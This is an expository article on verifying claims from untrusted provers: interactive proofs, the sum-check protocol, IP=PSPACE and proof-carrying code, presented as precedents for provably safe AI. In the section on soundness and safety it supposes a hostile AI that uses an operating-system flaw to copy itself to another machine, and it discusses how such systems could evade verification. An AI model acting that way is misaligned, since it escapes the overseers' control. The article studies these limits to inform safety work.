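# Untrusted provers in complexity theory, proof-carrying code and outsourced computation, as precedents for provable AI safety

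## What does it mean to check a claim without trusting its source?

In computer science, an untrusted prover is a party that makes a claim and supplies evidence for it to someone who has no reason to take its word. The prover may be a stranger on a network, a rented computer, a buggy program, or an enemy. Since the 1980s, researchers have developed ways for the recipient to rely on the claim by checking the evidence, regardless of its source. Interactive proofs grew out of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Proof-carrying code came from research on operating systems and programming languages in the 1990s. Verifiable outsourced computation lets a weak computer check what a powerful one has calculated for it. In the past few years, some AI safety researchers have cited this work as a precedent, reasoning that if a checker can cope with a hostile prover,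 perhaps people can use an AI system they do not trust.

### Finding and checking

Finding an answer often takes far more effort than checking one. Suppose we want two whole numbers, both larger than 1, whose product is 8633. Without a hint, the obvious method is to try the primes in order. The first 23 primes, from 2 to 83, all fail, and the next one, 89, divides 8633 to give 97. Someone who is given the pair 89 and 97 needs only one multiplication to check it.

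For a four-digit number, multiplying the factors instead of searching for them saves little time. For a six-hundred-digit number with two large prime factors, no publicly known method could finish the search on existing computers, while the multiplication still takes an instant. Nobody has proved that the search must be this hard. People believe it is because long efforts to find a fast method have failed. The product is also the same whoever sends the factors, so 89 and 97 multiply to 8633 even if a liar sent them.

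The prover is the party that sends the pair, and the verifier is the party that multiplies. The statement is the exact claim being checked, here "8633 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1". The pair is a certificate, a piece of data that lets a simple, fast procedure check the statement. A certificate supports only its statement. Multiplying 89 by 97 does not establish that they are prime, although they are. A prover who sent 7 and 143 for the number 1001 would pass the same test, but 143 is 11 × 13. A recipient who took that pair for the complete list of prime factors would be wrong.

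A certificate can also be a formal proof, in which every line is either an assumption or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. A short program can therefore check the proof line by line. *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates that the tools that search for such proofs have a few hundred thousand lines of constantly changing code, while the checkers have a few thousand. One of its examples concerns the rules that decide who may read data stored with Amazon Web Services. The number of possible requests is effectively infinite, so testing could not show that the rules exclude every outsider. A proof can show this, and people who check it don't have to trust the tool that found it.

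*Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, a 2015 survey by Walfish and Blumberg, points out that many ordinary computations have no natural check that takes less work than the computation itself. If someone adds up a million figures and reports the total, the obvious check is to add them up again. Much of the theory is about making checking easier than computing in such cases, usually with the help of random choices.

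### Completeness and soundness

A checking procedure needs two properties. Completeness means that the verifier accepts when the claim is true and the prover is honest. Soundness means that the verifier rejects when the claim is false, whatever the prover does. Each property may hold always or only with high probability. Checking a factorisation always has both. For example, no two whole numbers greater than 1 have the product 7, so no prover can convince the verifier that 7 is composite.

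The general definition goes back to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. They treat a statement as a string of symbols $x$ and ask whether $x$ belongs to some set $L$, for example the set of all composite numbers. Write $n$ for the length of $x$, $A$ for the honest prover and $B$ for the verifier. Then for every constant $k$ and all sufficiently long $x$:

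- if $x$ belongs to $L$, then $B$, talking to $A$, accepts with probability at least $1 - n^{-k}$;
- if $x$ does not belong to $L$, then $B$, talking to any machine $A'$ whatever, accepts with probability at most $n^{-k}$.

The chance of error shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the length, and repeating the check reduces it further. Suppose a false claim has an even chance of surviving one run of a protocol. If the verifier runs the protocol forty times with fresh random choices and accepts the claim only if every run succeeds, the chance of being fooled falls below one in a trillion.

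Completeness concerns only the prover $A$ that follows the prescribed steps, while soundness covers every possible prover $A'$. Goldwasser and colleagues put no limit on the computing power of $A'$, although the verifier $B$ must finish in time that grows only modestly (as a polynomial) with $n$. The verifier therefore does not need to know what program the prover is running. Many practical systems are sound only against provers with limited computing power, for instance provers that cannot break a particular code. Cryptographers call such proof systems arguments.

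A hostile prover can still keep silent, or send a nonsensical proof of a true claim. A rejection therefore shows only that the prover failed to convince the verifier this time. The verifier is left without an answer, but it has not accepted a false claim.

### What "whatever the prover does" covers

In Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's definition, "whatever the prover does" covers only what the prover can do within a formal model. They model the prover and verifier as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each machine has its own work tape and its own supply of random bits. Both can read the statement, and they interact only through messages on two further tapes, one for each direction.

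A strategy for the prover is a rule that takes the statement, the messages so far and the prover's own coin tosses, and gives the next string to send. Soundness covers every such rule, including rules that no physical computer could carry out, so it covers lies, threats and answers that shift with each question. It does not cover a prover that reads the verifier's random bits before the verifier has used them, rewrites the verifier's program, or bribes the technician who reads out the verdict, because these actions fall outside the definition of a strategy.

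Several of the protocols that Walfish and Blumberg survey have the verifier inspect a very long encoded record at a few randomly chosen places. If the prover learns those places in advance, it can arrange its answers to fool the verifier, and the guarantee no longer holds even though the program and the mathematics have not changed.

The trusted computing base is all the software, hardware and definitions that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. For the claim that 8633 is composite, it includes the multiplication routine, the processor, and the test that both factors exceed 1. Without that test, the verifier would accept 1 and 7 as evidence that 7 is composite. The prover is outside the base, which is the main appeal of the approach. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) contrasts this approach with relying on a cryptographic signature to show that a program comes from a trusted person,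 since trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. With a proof attached to the program, the recipient has to trust only its own implementation of a simple checking algorithm and the soundness of its own rules.

Proof assistants, which are programs for writing machine-checked proofs, work the same way. A small part called the kernel checks whether each proof is valid, and as long as the kernel is correct, mistakes in the rest of the software cannot turn a false statement into a theorem.

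### Three kinds of message

In an interactive proof, the prover answers questions that the verifier picks at random. A prover making a false claim will, with high probability, give inconsistent answers, so a verifier with modest computing power can catch a prover with unlimited power.

In proof-carrying code, the computer that will run a program, called the host, publishes a safety policy. The prover sends the host a program with a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. The host checks the proof once, then runs the program without monitoring it. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) tested this on small programs that filter network traffic inside an operating system, and checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

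In verifiable outsourced computation, the prover sends a result and a proof of the statement "this program, run on this input, produces this output". Checking the proof must take much less computation than running the program again. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; full version of a 2008 conference paper) mentions volunteers who search for very large primes on their home computers. A malicious volunteer could falsely report that a range of numbers contains no prime of the kind wanted, and the organisers would like to check such a report without repeating the search.

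AI safety researchers see a similar problem in advanced AI, which may be both more capable than its overseers and hostile to them. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make proof-carrying code a fundamental component of their proposal, because "regardless of how intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood." Proofs are also easy to check, and their validity does not depend on whether the AI's aims match those its developers intended, so people can use what the AI produces without first settling whether it is honest. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compares the task to looking for a needle in a haystack, where recognising the needle is much easier than finding it. A person writes the specification, the AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a checker of some 300 lines of Python examines the proof.

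The argument relies on the soundness of the older models, so it also depends on their conditions. The most important one here is the message-only assumption, which is that the prover can affect the verifier and the world only through the messages it sends. In an interactive proof, this is true by definition because of how the tapes are arranged. With proof-carrying code, a program's author sends the host a file, which does nothing until the host has checked it. In outsourced computation, a client receives an output and some accompanying data from a remote server, and for most purposes can reasonably assume that the server has no other way to affect it. But an AI system may run on its developers' own computers, talk to their staff and operate software tools. For such a system, the message-only assumption is an engineering claim with several parts, and it can be false.

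### Soundness and safety

Soundness means that the verifier accepts no false statement, while safety means that no harm occurs. The two are easy to confuse, particularly when the statement contains the word "safe", but either can fail without the other. A verifier that wrongly accepts 7 as a composite number is unsound, but the error probably harms no one. More worryingly, harm can occur even when every statement the verifier accepts is true.

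A valid proof shows only that a program obeys the stated policy. Necula and Lee describe an operating system that keeps a table with an entry for each user's process, made up of a tag and a word of data. A program supplied by a user may read its own entry and may change the data word if the tag is not zero, but it may not touch anybody else's entry. A valid proof guarantees that the program respects those limits. But the policy puts no condition on the value the program writes, so a program that fills its own data word with garbage passes as easily as a useful one. Similarly, Necula and Lee note that tampering with a program on its way to the host can go undetected only if the altered program still obeys the policy. Whether obeying the policy is enough depends on the judgement of whoever wrote it.

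Claims about the physical world raise a further difficulty, because the proof applies only to a model of that world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that combine a safety specification, a verifier and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's surroundings behave. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The framework asks that the model include every future effect of the AI that bears on the specification, and that it err on the side of caution where feasible. But if an AI recommends drug doses and its world model omits an interaction between two medicines, the proof about the model remains valid even if the recommended doses make a patient ill.

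An AI system may also cause harm that has nothing to do with any statement. A verifier could multiply 89 and 97 and reach the correct verdict on 8633 while the AI system that sent the pair uses a flaw in the operating system to copy itself to another machine.

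## How can a weak verifier catch an all-powerful prover?

The factors 89 and 97 make a good certificate because the prover is claiming that something exists and can hand it over. Claims that something does not exist are harder to certify. Suppose a prover claims that a map with thousands of regions cannot be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ. One valid colouring would refute the claim, but no known kind of short evidence would prove it for every map where it is true.

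NP is the class of problems in which every true claim has a certificate that a verifier can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. In the mid-1980s Goldwasser and colleagues widened the idea of a proof by letting the verifier toss coins, question the prover and tolerate a tiny chance of error. László Babai independently proposed a similar scheme as a game between King Arthur, who can do only ordinary calculations, and the wizard Merlin, whose computing power is unlimited.

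### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the relabelling. Some pairs are clearly not isomorphic because they differ in an obvious way, such as the number of lines. Checking every relabelling would settle the other pairs, but 20 points can be relabelled in about 2.4 billion billion ways. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method that settles every pair, or a short certificate that works for every non-isomorphic pair.

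Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave an interactive proof instead. Call the two graphs $G_0$ and $G_1$. The prover claims that they are not isomorphic, and one round goes as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin and picks $G_0$ for heads or $G_1$ for tails.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, $H$, to the prover.
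3. The prover replies with the graph that it thinks $H$ came from.
4. The verifier compares the reply with its coin and rejects the claim if they differ.

Suppose $G_0$ is four points joined in a row and $G_1$ is a star, with one central point joined to the other three. Both have three lines, but only the star has a point that lies on all three, and shuffling doesn't change that. An honest prover therefore answers correctly every time.

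Now suppose the prover is lying, and both graphs are four points in a row with different labels. There are 12 ways to label such a row, and after a random shuffle each is equally likely, whichever graph the verifier started from. So $H$ carries no information about the coin, and no amount of computing power would let the prover recover the result from it. The prover guesses right with probability 1/2 in each round, so it passes all 20 rounds with probability $1/2^{20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576. Goldreich and colleagues have the verifier send all the shuffled graphs at once, and with $m$ graphs the chance of fooling it is at most $2^{-m}$.

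Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier used the same idea with numbers. The prover claims that a number $y$ is not a square modulo $x$, where "modulo $x$" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by $x$. The verifier secretly chooses whether to send a random square or $y$ times a random square, and asks the prover which it sent. The squares modulo 7, leaving out 0, are 1, 2 and 4. If $y$ is 3, the second kind of message is always 3, 5 or 6, so the prover can tell. If $y$ is 2, the second kind is again 1, 2 or 4 with equal chances, so the prover has to guess. Anyone can check the claim modulo 7 by listing the squares, but nobody knows a fast way to check it without the prover's help when $x$ is large and the verifier doesn't know its factors.

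In both protocols the verifier ends up with good reason to believe the claim but has no proof it can show to anyone else. Because it knew the coin tosses, it could have written out the whole conversation, including the correct replies, without a prover. So the record would convince someone else only if they already trusted the verifier to have kept its coins secret until the replies arrived.

### The definition and its error probabilities

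*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) keeps the two conditions of the original definition but allows much larger errors. The verifier must accept with probability at least 2/3 when $x$ is in the set $L$ and the prover is honest, and with probability at most 1/3 for any prover when $x$ is not in $L$. IP is the class of all sets that have such a proof system.

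Both definitions give the same class despite the allowed error of 1/3, because the verifier can repeat the protocol with fresh coins and go with the majority. With three runs, the chance that the majority is wrong falls from 1/3 to at most 7/27, or about 0.26. With $k$ runs it is at most $e^{-k/18}$, which is below one in a trillion for 500 runs. A cheating prover gains nothing by coordinating its lies across successive runs, because the limit of 1/3 holds for each run whatever happened in the earlier ones.

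When the honest prover always succeeds, as in the graph protocol, the verifier can reject after a single failure, and 26 runs are enough.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

Lund and colleagues recall that theorists generally believed IP to be not much larger than NP. In particular, theorists doubted that IP contained problems as hard as proving that a map has no three-colouring. Three results in a month changed that view. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, from a course at Boston University, Nisan found a proof system with several provers for a hard counting problem on 27 November 1989. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan reduced the provers to one on 13 December, and Adi Shamir extended the result much further on 26 December.

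Their method grew into what computer scientists now call the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check a sum with an enormous number of terms by evaluating the formula for a term just once. A small case shows how. We work with whole numbers modulo 101, so the only numbers are 0 to 100, and 99 + 5 makes 3. Because 101 is prime, we can also divide by anything except 0, which makes these numbers a finite field. Let

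$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_1x_2 + 3x_2.$$

When each variable is 0 or 1, $g$ has four values: $g(0,0)=0$, $g(0,1)=3$, $g(1,0)=1$ and $g(1,1)=6$. They add up to 10. The verifier could add four numbers itself, but with 60 variables there would be over a billion billion terms, and the protocol would take 60 rounds instead of two.

First, an honest prover. It claims that the total is 10, leaves the first variable open as $X$, adds over the second variable, and sends

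$$g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 4X + 3.$$

The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10. Then it picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 6, sends it to the prover, and computes $4 \times 6 + 3 = 27$. The prover must now show that $g(6,0) + g(6,1) = 27$, a sum of two terms instead of four. In the second round the prover sends $g(6, X) = 15X + 6$. The verifier checks that $6 + 21 = 27$ and picks another random number, say 10. The prover's polynomial at 10 is 156, which is 55 modulo 101. Finally, the verifier computes $g(6, 10) = 6 + 120 + 30 = 156$ directly from $g$, also gets 55, and accepts.

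Now suppose the prover claims 11. It cannot send $4X + 3$, because the verifier would add 3 and 7 and reject. It might send $5X + 3$, whose values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 8. This agrees with the honest polynomial only at $X = 0$. If the verifier picked 0, both polynomials would give 3, so the prover's remaining claim would be true. The prover could then answer every later question honestly, and the verifier would accept the false total. If the verifier picks 6, the false polynomial gives 33, but the true value is 27.

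The prover must now defend 33 as the value of $g(6,0) + g(6,1)$. The honest second message, $15X + 6$, adds up to 27, so the prover has to lie again. It could send $21X + 6$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to $6 + 27 = 33$. Again the false polynomial agrees with the true one only at $X = 0$. If the verifier picks 10, the false polynomial gives 216, which is 14 modulo 101, while the verifier's own calculation of $g(6,10)$ gives 55, so the verifier rejects. Both lies passed the check on their sum, and only the last step exposed them. The MIT course notes *SumCheck* (2026) have an example modulo 7 in which the same thing happens.

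### How often a cheat gets through

In general, let $g$ be a polynomial in $m$ variables over a field $F$ with $|F|$ elements, where no variable appears to a power higher than $d$.

Two different polynomials in one variable, both of degree at most $d$, can agree at no more than $d$ points. Their difference is a polynomial of degree at most $d$ that isn't zero everywhere, and such a polynomial has at most $d$ roots. If the prover's current claim is false, the honest message fails the verifier's check, so the prover has to send a different polynomial. The verifier then picks a random point, and with probability at most $d/|F|$ it lands where the false polynomial agrees with the honest one. Otherwise the prover starts the next round with another false claim. After the last round there is nobody left to persuade, because the verifier evaluates $g$ for itself. There are $m$ chances for a lucky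 hit, so

$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts a false total}] \le \frac{m\,d}{|F|}.$$

In the example $m = 2$ and $d = 1$, so the bound is 2/101, just under 2 percent.

A cheating prover can get very close to this bound of 1.98 percent. In each round, its false line crosses the honest one at only one point, and it can choose any point except 51. (A crossing there would give both lines the same sum at 0 and 1, since $51 + 51 = 1$ modulo 101.) The best possible cheat succeeds with probability $1/101$ in the first round and, if that fails, $1/101$ in the second, for a total of 201/10,201, or 1.97 percent.

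The verifier also has to check the degree of each message. Otherwise the prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 that equals 4 at $X = 0$ and matches $4X + 3$ everywhere else. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, and it would fool the verifier in 100 of 101 cases.

An error of 2 percent is far too high for serious use, since a prover that submitted a thousand false totals could expect about 20 to pass. In a larger field of size $2^{61} - 1$, which is prime, the same two-round protocol has an error below one in a billion billion. With 60 variables of degree 2, the bound is $120/2^{61}$, or about one in 19 quadrillion. Thaler (2023) reports in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that fields of between $2^{128}$ and $2^{256}$ elements are often used in practice. These bounds limit the chance that a given false claim will pass. The chance that a claim is false given that it passed also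 depends on how often the prover lies.

The modulus also affects what the claim means. In the example, a prover may claim a total of 111 instead of 10, and the verifier will rightly accept it because the two are equal modulo 101. To establish the total in ordinary whole numbers, the modulus must be larger than any possible total.

### From sums to claims of absence

The map that nobody can colour fits into this scheme once we turn logic into arithmetic. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, then "$a$ and $b$" becomes $ab$, "not $a$" becomes $1 - a$, and "$a$ or $b$" becomes $a + b - ab$. A formula becomes a polynomial that equals 1 when the variables make the formula true and 0 when they don't. Summing the polynomial over all 0/1 settings of the variables therefore counts the settings that make the formula true. For example, "$x$ and not $x$" becomes $x(1 - x)$, which is 0 at both $x =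 0$ and $x = 1$, so its count is 0.

We can write "this is a good three-colouring of the map" as such a formula, with a few variables for the colour of each region. No good colouring exists exactly when the sum is zero, and a prover can use sum-check to convince the verifier that it is. The polynomial's degree in each variable is at most the number of times that variable appears in the formula, so the messages stay short. At the end the verifier uses the formula to evaluate the polynomial at one random point, without looking through the colourings or needing the prover to list them.

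Lund and colleagues credit this version to Babai and Fortnow and to Shamir. Their own paper dealt with the permanent. Suppose a table has a row for each of $N$ workers and a column for each of $N$ jobs, with a 1 wherever the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent of the table is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. In their protocol, the prover's claim about the whole table is broken into claims about smaller tables. The verifier then merges these claims two at a time by asking about a random table on the line through both. With high probability, a false claim stays false through the merging until only a one-entry table is left, where the verifier can see the mistake. The protocol works modulo a prime larger than $N!$, because the permanent of such a table cannot exceed $N!$, and the probability of error is below $N^3/N!$. For 20 workers this is about three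 in a quadrillion.

Counting problems of this kind are at least as hard as every problem in NP and every problem in which the prover claims that no certificate exists. Lund and colleagues therefore obtained interactive proofs for all of these problems.

### IP = PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input. In one example, two players take turns setting the variables of a formula to 0 or 1, and the first player wins if the formula comes out true. The problem is to decide whether the first player has a winning strategy. With 100 variables, there are $2^{100}$ ways to play the game, too many for any computer to go through. But the search would need little memory, because the computer could reuse the same space for each line of play.

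Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly the problems in PSPACE. So a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier that the first player can force a win in a game with polynomially many moves, although the verifier has time to check only a tiny fraction of the ways to play. The conference version, *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990), also states that the protocol uses only public coins, meaning the verifier lets the prover see its coin tosses.

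The proof turns the game into arithmetic too. If $a$ and $b$ stand for the outcomes of a player's two options, the first player wins on their own turn if either option wins, which gives $a + b - ab$, and on the opponent's turn only if both do, which gives $ab$. Each turn multiplies two polynomials, which can double the degree in the variables that the players set earlier. After many turns the prover could no longer write its message in a reasonable time, and the bound $md/|F|$ would be useless. Shamir added extra variables to keep the degree low. Shen soon found a way to lower it directly, by replacing $x^2$ with $x$. Because $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, this doesn't change any value that matters in the game, and the prover and verifier can run a sum-check round for each replacement.

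The other half of the theorem, that nothing outside PSPACE has an interactive proof, is easier to prove. All the possible conversations between the verifier and a prover form a branching tree. A computer can go through this tree one branch at a time, in polynomial memory, averaging over the coin tosses at each of the verifier's turns and taking the reply with the best chance of success at each of the prover's. This gives the highest probability with which any prover could make the verifier accept. The claim is true if that probability is at least 2/3 and false if it is at most 1/3.

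The same calculation shows that a machine with polynomial memory and enough time can play as well as any prover, a result that Goldwasser and colleagues attribute to Feldman. More power than that doesn't help a dishonest prover.

Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also implies that a capable prover can prove whichever answer to a PSPACE problem is correct. The definition alone does not give this, because it requires a convincing proof only when $x$ is in $L$, and Goldreich and colleagues had pointed out that an interactive proof for one side does not guarantee one for the other. But a machine that decides a PSPACE problem can decide the opposite problem by reversing its answer, so the opposite problem is also in PSPACE and, since IP equals PSPACE, has an interactive proof too.

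### Why the verifier needs randomness

Suppose the verifier in the sum-check example always chose 6 as its first question. The prover who claims 11 could then send $59X + 77$. Modulo 101, its values at 0 and 1 are 77 and 35, which add up to 11, and its value at 6 is 27, which is the true value. The prover could then answer honestly and would succeed every time. A prover that learned a random choice in advance could cheat in the same way.

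A cleverer fixed rule can't solve this problem. If the verifier tosses no coins, the prover can work out every question beforehand and send the entire conversation in one message, and the verifier need only check that it would have accepted. That message is an ordinary certificate, so the problem was already in NP. Goldreich and colleagues note that interactive proofs with deterministic verifiers give exactly NP.

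Letting the verifier toss coins doesn't take us beyond NP either if it must never accept a false claim. In that case, no accepting conversation exists for a false claim, whatever the coins. Any accepting conversation for a true claim is then a certificate, which puts the claim in NP. Goldreich and colleagues point out that going beyond NP requires a small chance of accepting a false claim, whereas one can always remove the chance of rejecting a true one.

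Randomness also seems to need interaction to extend what a verifier can check. Thaler describes the class of problems for which the prover sends a single message and the verifier then tosses coins to check it. Many researchers believe that this class is no larger than NP.

Protocols differ in what the verifier has to hide. In the graph protocol, the prover must never see the coin. In sum-check, the verifier sends its random numbers openly, and the only requirement is that the prover send each polynomial before it sees the next number. Goldwasser and Sipser showed that secret coins don't make proofs more powerful, since any problem with a secret-coin proof also has a public-coin one. Goldwasser and colleagues thought both versions were worth keeping, because protocols are easier to design with secret coins and general theorems are easier to prove with public ones.

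### What unlimited power does for the prover

The error bounds above do not depend on the prover's speed, memory or intelligence. In the graph protocol, the prover has to guess the result of a coin toss from a message that carries no information about it. In sum-check, the prover has to commit to a polynomial before a random point is chosen, and the polynomial can have only so many roots. Making the prover a million times faster would not change the 2/101 limit. Goldwasser and colleagues, who call the verifier B, write that "It is enough for B to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses."

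Arguments give a weaker guarantee than interactive proofs because they are sound only against provers with limited computing power. A convincing proof of a false claim may exist, and the verifier is protected only because nobody can find it in a reasonable time. Goldreich and colleagues describe fooling such a verifier as infeasible rather than impossible. Anyone who relies on an argument has to estimate what the prover can compute and consider that it might find a fast way to break the underlying cryptography. The soundness of an interactive proof does not depend on cryptography. With two provers that cannot communicate with each other, a verifier can check problems that researchers believe are harder than those it can check with one.

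The theorem promises much less about what the prover can achieve. Completeness requires only that a prover able to defend each true claim exists mathematically. The theorem doesn't help anyone build such a prover or find out which claims are true. If the first player has a winning strategy in the game with 100 variables, the theorem guarantees that some prover could convince the verifier, but a real machine that can't work out the polynomials can't produce that prover's messages.

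A prover that knows the answer may still be unable to convince the verifier of it. To show that a map has no three-colouring, the honest prover in the protocol of Lund and colleagues has to answer counting questions, which seem to be much harder than deciding whether a colouring exists. They asked whether some other protocol would need only a prover that can decide whether a colouring exists.

An honest prover needs only the ability to compute permanents to prove claims about them, because the verifier asks it only about permanents. Lund and colleagues used this to check software. The verifier treats any program that is supposed to compute permanents as the prover and questions it about other tables. With high confidence, the verifier either accepts the program's answer for the original table or concludes that the program gets some table wrong. In the second case, it doesn't learn the right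 answer.

Shamir's protocol requires far more computation from the prover. According to the MIT notes, proving the result of a computation that uses $S$ units of memory takes the prover at least $2^{S \log S}$ steps. If we count memory in bits and take logarithms to base 2, $S = 30$ gives about $10^{44}$ steps. A computation with 30 bits of memory has only about a billion possible states, so anyone could run it to the end in seconds.

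## How does proof-carrying code let a host run a stranger's program?

In proof-carrying code, the prover sends a program that the host wants to run, whereas the messages in an interactive proof serve only to convince the verifier of a statement. The usual example of a host is an operating system's kernel, the core program that can read and write all of a computer's memory. Users sometimes want to install their own small programs in the kernel because passing every network packet to a program outside it is slow, but a faulty or malicious one could overwrite anything in memory.

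A kernel can guard against this by translating the program one instruction at a time and checking each step, or by inserting extra checks into the program. Both slow the program down. Necula and Lee wanted to run ordinary machine code at full speed, with no added checks. Their design has five steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. This includes a precondition, which describes the state of the machine when the host starts the program, and the logical rules that proofs may use.
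2. The producer, who is the prover in this scheme, runs a tool called a verification-condition generator on the program. The tool turns the machine code into a logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program never breaks the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the host the program with the proof.
4. The host runs its own copy of the generator on the program it received, and checks that the proof proves the resulting formula.
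5. The host loads the program and runs it as often as it likes.

In step 4 the host computes the formula itself, so a producer can't get a dangerous program accepted by attaching a correct proof of something else.

### A kernel table

Take the kernel table from the first section, where a process may change the data word in its own entry only if the entry's tag is not zero. Suppose that one process's tag is at address 1000 and its data word at 1008, so that the next process's entry begins at 1016. The kernel starts the process's program with the address of the tag, 1000, in a register called $r_0$. (A register is a storage slot inside the processor.)

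Write $M[a]$ for the word stored at address $a$, $\mathrm{rd}(a)$ for "the program may read address $a$" and $\mathrm{wr}(a)$ for "the program may write to address $a$". The kernel's precondition is then

$$\mathrm{rd}(r_0), \qquad \mathrm{rd}(r_0+8), \qquad \text{if } M[r_0] \neq 0 \text{ then } \mathrm{wr}(r_0+8),$$

together with the condition that $r_0$ holds a whole number from 0 to $2^{64}-1$, as every 64-bit register does.

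Necula and Lee's example program adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it. The generator starts at the last instruction and works back to the first, asking at each one what must be true for the rest of the program to be safe:

| Instruction | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|
| 7. Return | nothing |
| 6. Store $r_0$ at address $r_1$ | $\mathrm{wr}(r_1)$ |
| 5. If $r_2 = 0$, skip to 7 | if $r_2 \neq 0$ then $\mathrm{wr}(r_1)$ |
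| 4. Add 1 to $r_0$ | the same as for 5 |
| 3. Load $r_2$ from address $r_1 - 8$ | $\mathrm{rd}(r_1-8)$, and if $M[r_1-8] \neq 0$ then $\mathrm{wr}(r_1)$ |
| 2. Load $r_0$ from address $r_0 + 8$ | $\mathrm{rd}(r_0+8)$, and the same as for 3 |
| 1. Set $r_1$ to $r_0 + 8$ | $\mathrm{rd}(r_0+8)$, $\mathrm{rd}(r_0+8-8)$, and if $M[r_0+8-8] \neq 0$ then $\mathrm{wr}(r_0+8)$ |

The generator follows a fixed rule for each type of instruction. For a load, it requires that the address be readable and replaces the register in the condition with the loaded value. At instruction 3, for example, $r_2$ becomes $M[r_1-8]$. The verification condition is that, for every value of $r_0$ and every state of memory, the precondition implies the condition at the program's top line, shown in the bottom row of the table.

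The proof is short because $r_0 + 8 - 8 = r_0$, so each requirement in the bottom row is already in the precondition. The precondition includes the range of $r_0$ because 64-bit numbers wrap round to 0 after $2^{64}-1$. Adding 8 and subtracting it again gives back the original number only if that number fitted in a register to begin with.

Necula and Lee justify the method with an imaginary processor that checks every read and write and stops at a forbidden one. They prove that a program with a valid proof never attempts a forbidden read or write on this processor if it starts in a state that satisfies the precondition. Since none of the checks would fail for such a program, a real processor without them behaves the same way. The imaginary processor leaves out the cache, timing and interrupts, and attacks such as Spectre later exploited this kind of gap. Checking the proof involves no randomness,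 so if the rules are sound, a program that breaks the policy cannot pass, however clever its author.

### Changing the program or the proof

Suppose an attacker deletes instruction 5, so that the program writes to the data word regardless of the tag. The host's generator then produces a formula that requires $\mathrm{wr}(r_0+8)$ unconditionally. The old proof doesn't prove this formula, and no other proof can, because the precondition allows the write only when the tag is not zero. Or suppose the attacker changes instruction 6 to store at $r_1 + 8$, which in our example is address 1016, the next process's tag. The formula then requires $\mathrm{wr}(r_0+16)$, and nothing in the precondition allows that write.

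If the attacker alters the proof instead, it either breaks a logical rule or proves a different formula, and the host rejects it in both cases. If the attacker alters both the program and the proof, and the new proof is a valid proof of the new formula, then the altered program is also safe.

The host will still accept some altered programs. If instruction 4 adds 2 instead of 1, the formula stays the same, because none of the later requirements mentions $r_0$. The host accepts the altered program with the old proof, and the process's data word goes up by 2 each time.

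### Checking a proof by checking types

Programming languages often give each value a type, such as "number" or "text", and reject a program that multiplies two pieces of text. Necula used the same mechanism to check proofs, in a notation called the Edinburgh Logical Framework, or LF. Every formula becomes a type, and a proof of the formula becomes a value of that type. The rule that lets us conclude "$P$ and $R$" from $P$ and $R$ becomes a function that takes a proof of $P$ and a proof of $R$ and returns a proof of "$P$ and $R$". Giving this function a proof of $Q$ in place of a proof of $P$ is a type error, which the type-checker catches.

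The host can therefore use the same type-checker for every policy, because a new policy is a new list of typed constants. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C code, short enough that a host's operator could write their own instead of trusting it. The checker verified the proof for the kernel table in 1.4 milliseconds. The proof assistants Rocq and Lean also check proofs by type-checking.

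### Loops

A generator that works backwards through a program would never finish if it had to follow every possible number of passes through each loop. The producer therefore supplies a loop invariant for each one, a condition that is true every time the program reaches the start of the loop.

For example, suppose a program reads a network packet eight bytes at a time, at positions $i = 0, 8, 16$ and so on, and stops when $i$ reaches the length of the packet. The policy allows reads at any non-negative multiple of 8 that is less than the length. A suitable invariant is "$i$ is a non-negative multiple of 8". The generator then requires proofs that the invariant holds at the start, when $i = 0$, and that if it holds on one pass, the read is allowed and the invariant still holds after $i$ increases by 8.

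The host doesn't have to trust the invariant, because a bad one only leaves the producer without a proof. If the producer claimed that $i$ is always 0, the claim would be true at the start, but the producer couldn't prove it for the next pass, when $i$ is 8. If the producer offered an invariant that is true but useless, such as "$i$ is a number", the producer couldn't use it to prove that the read stays inside the packet.

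Finding good invariants is the hard part. Necula and Lee could not find them for machine code with their tools, so they wrote the invariants by hand for a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum, a number used to detect errors in a packet. The routine ran twice as fast as the standard version in the kernel, and the host took 3.6 milliseconds to check the proof.

No method can find a proof for every safe program, so a producer may be unable to get a safe program accepted as written. If it can't prove that an address is always within bounds, it can add an instruction that tests the address, which makes the proof easy but slows the program somewhat. Necula and Lee's system left this choice to the producer.

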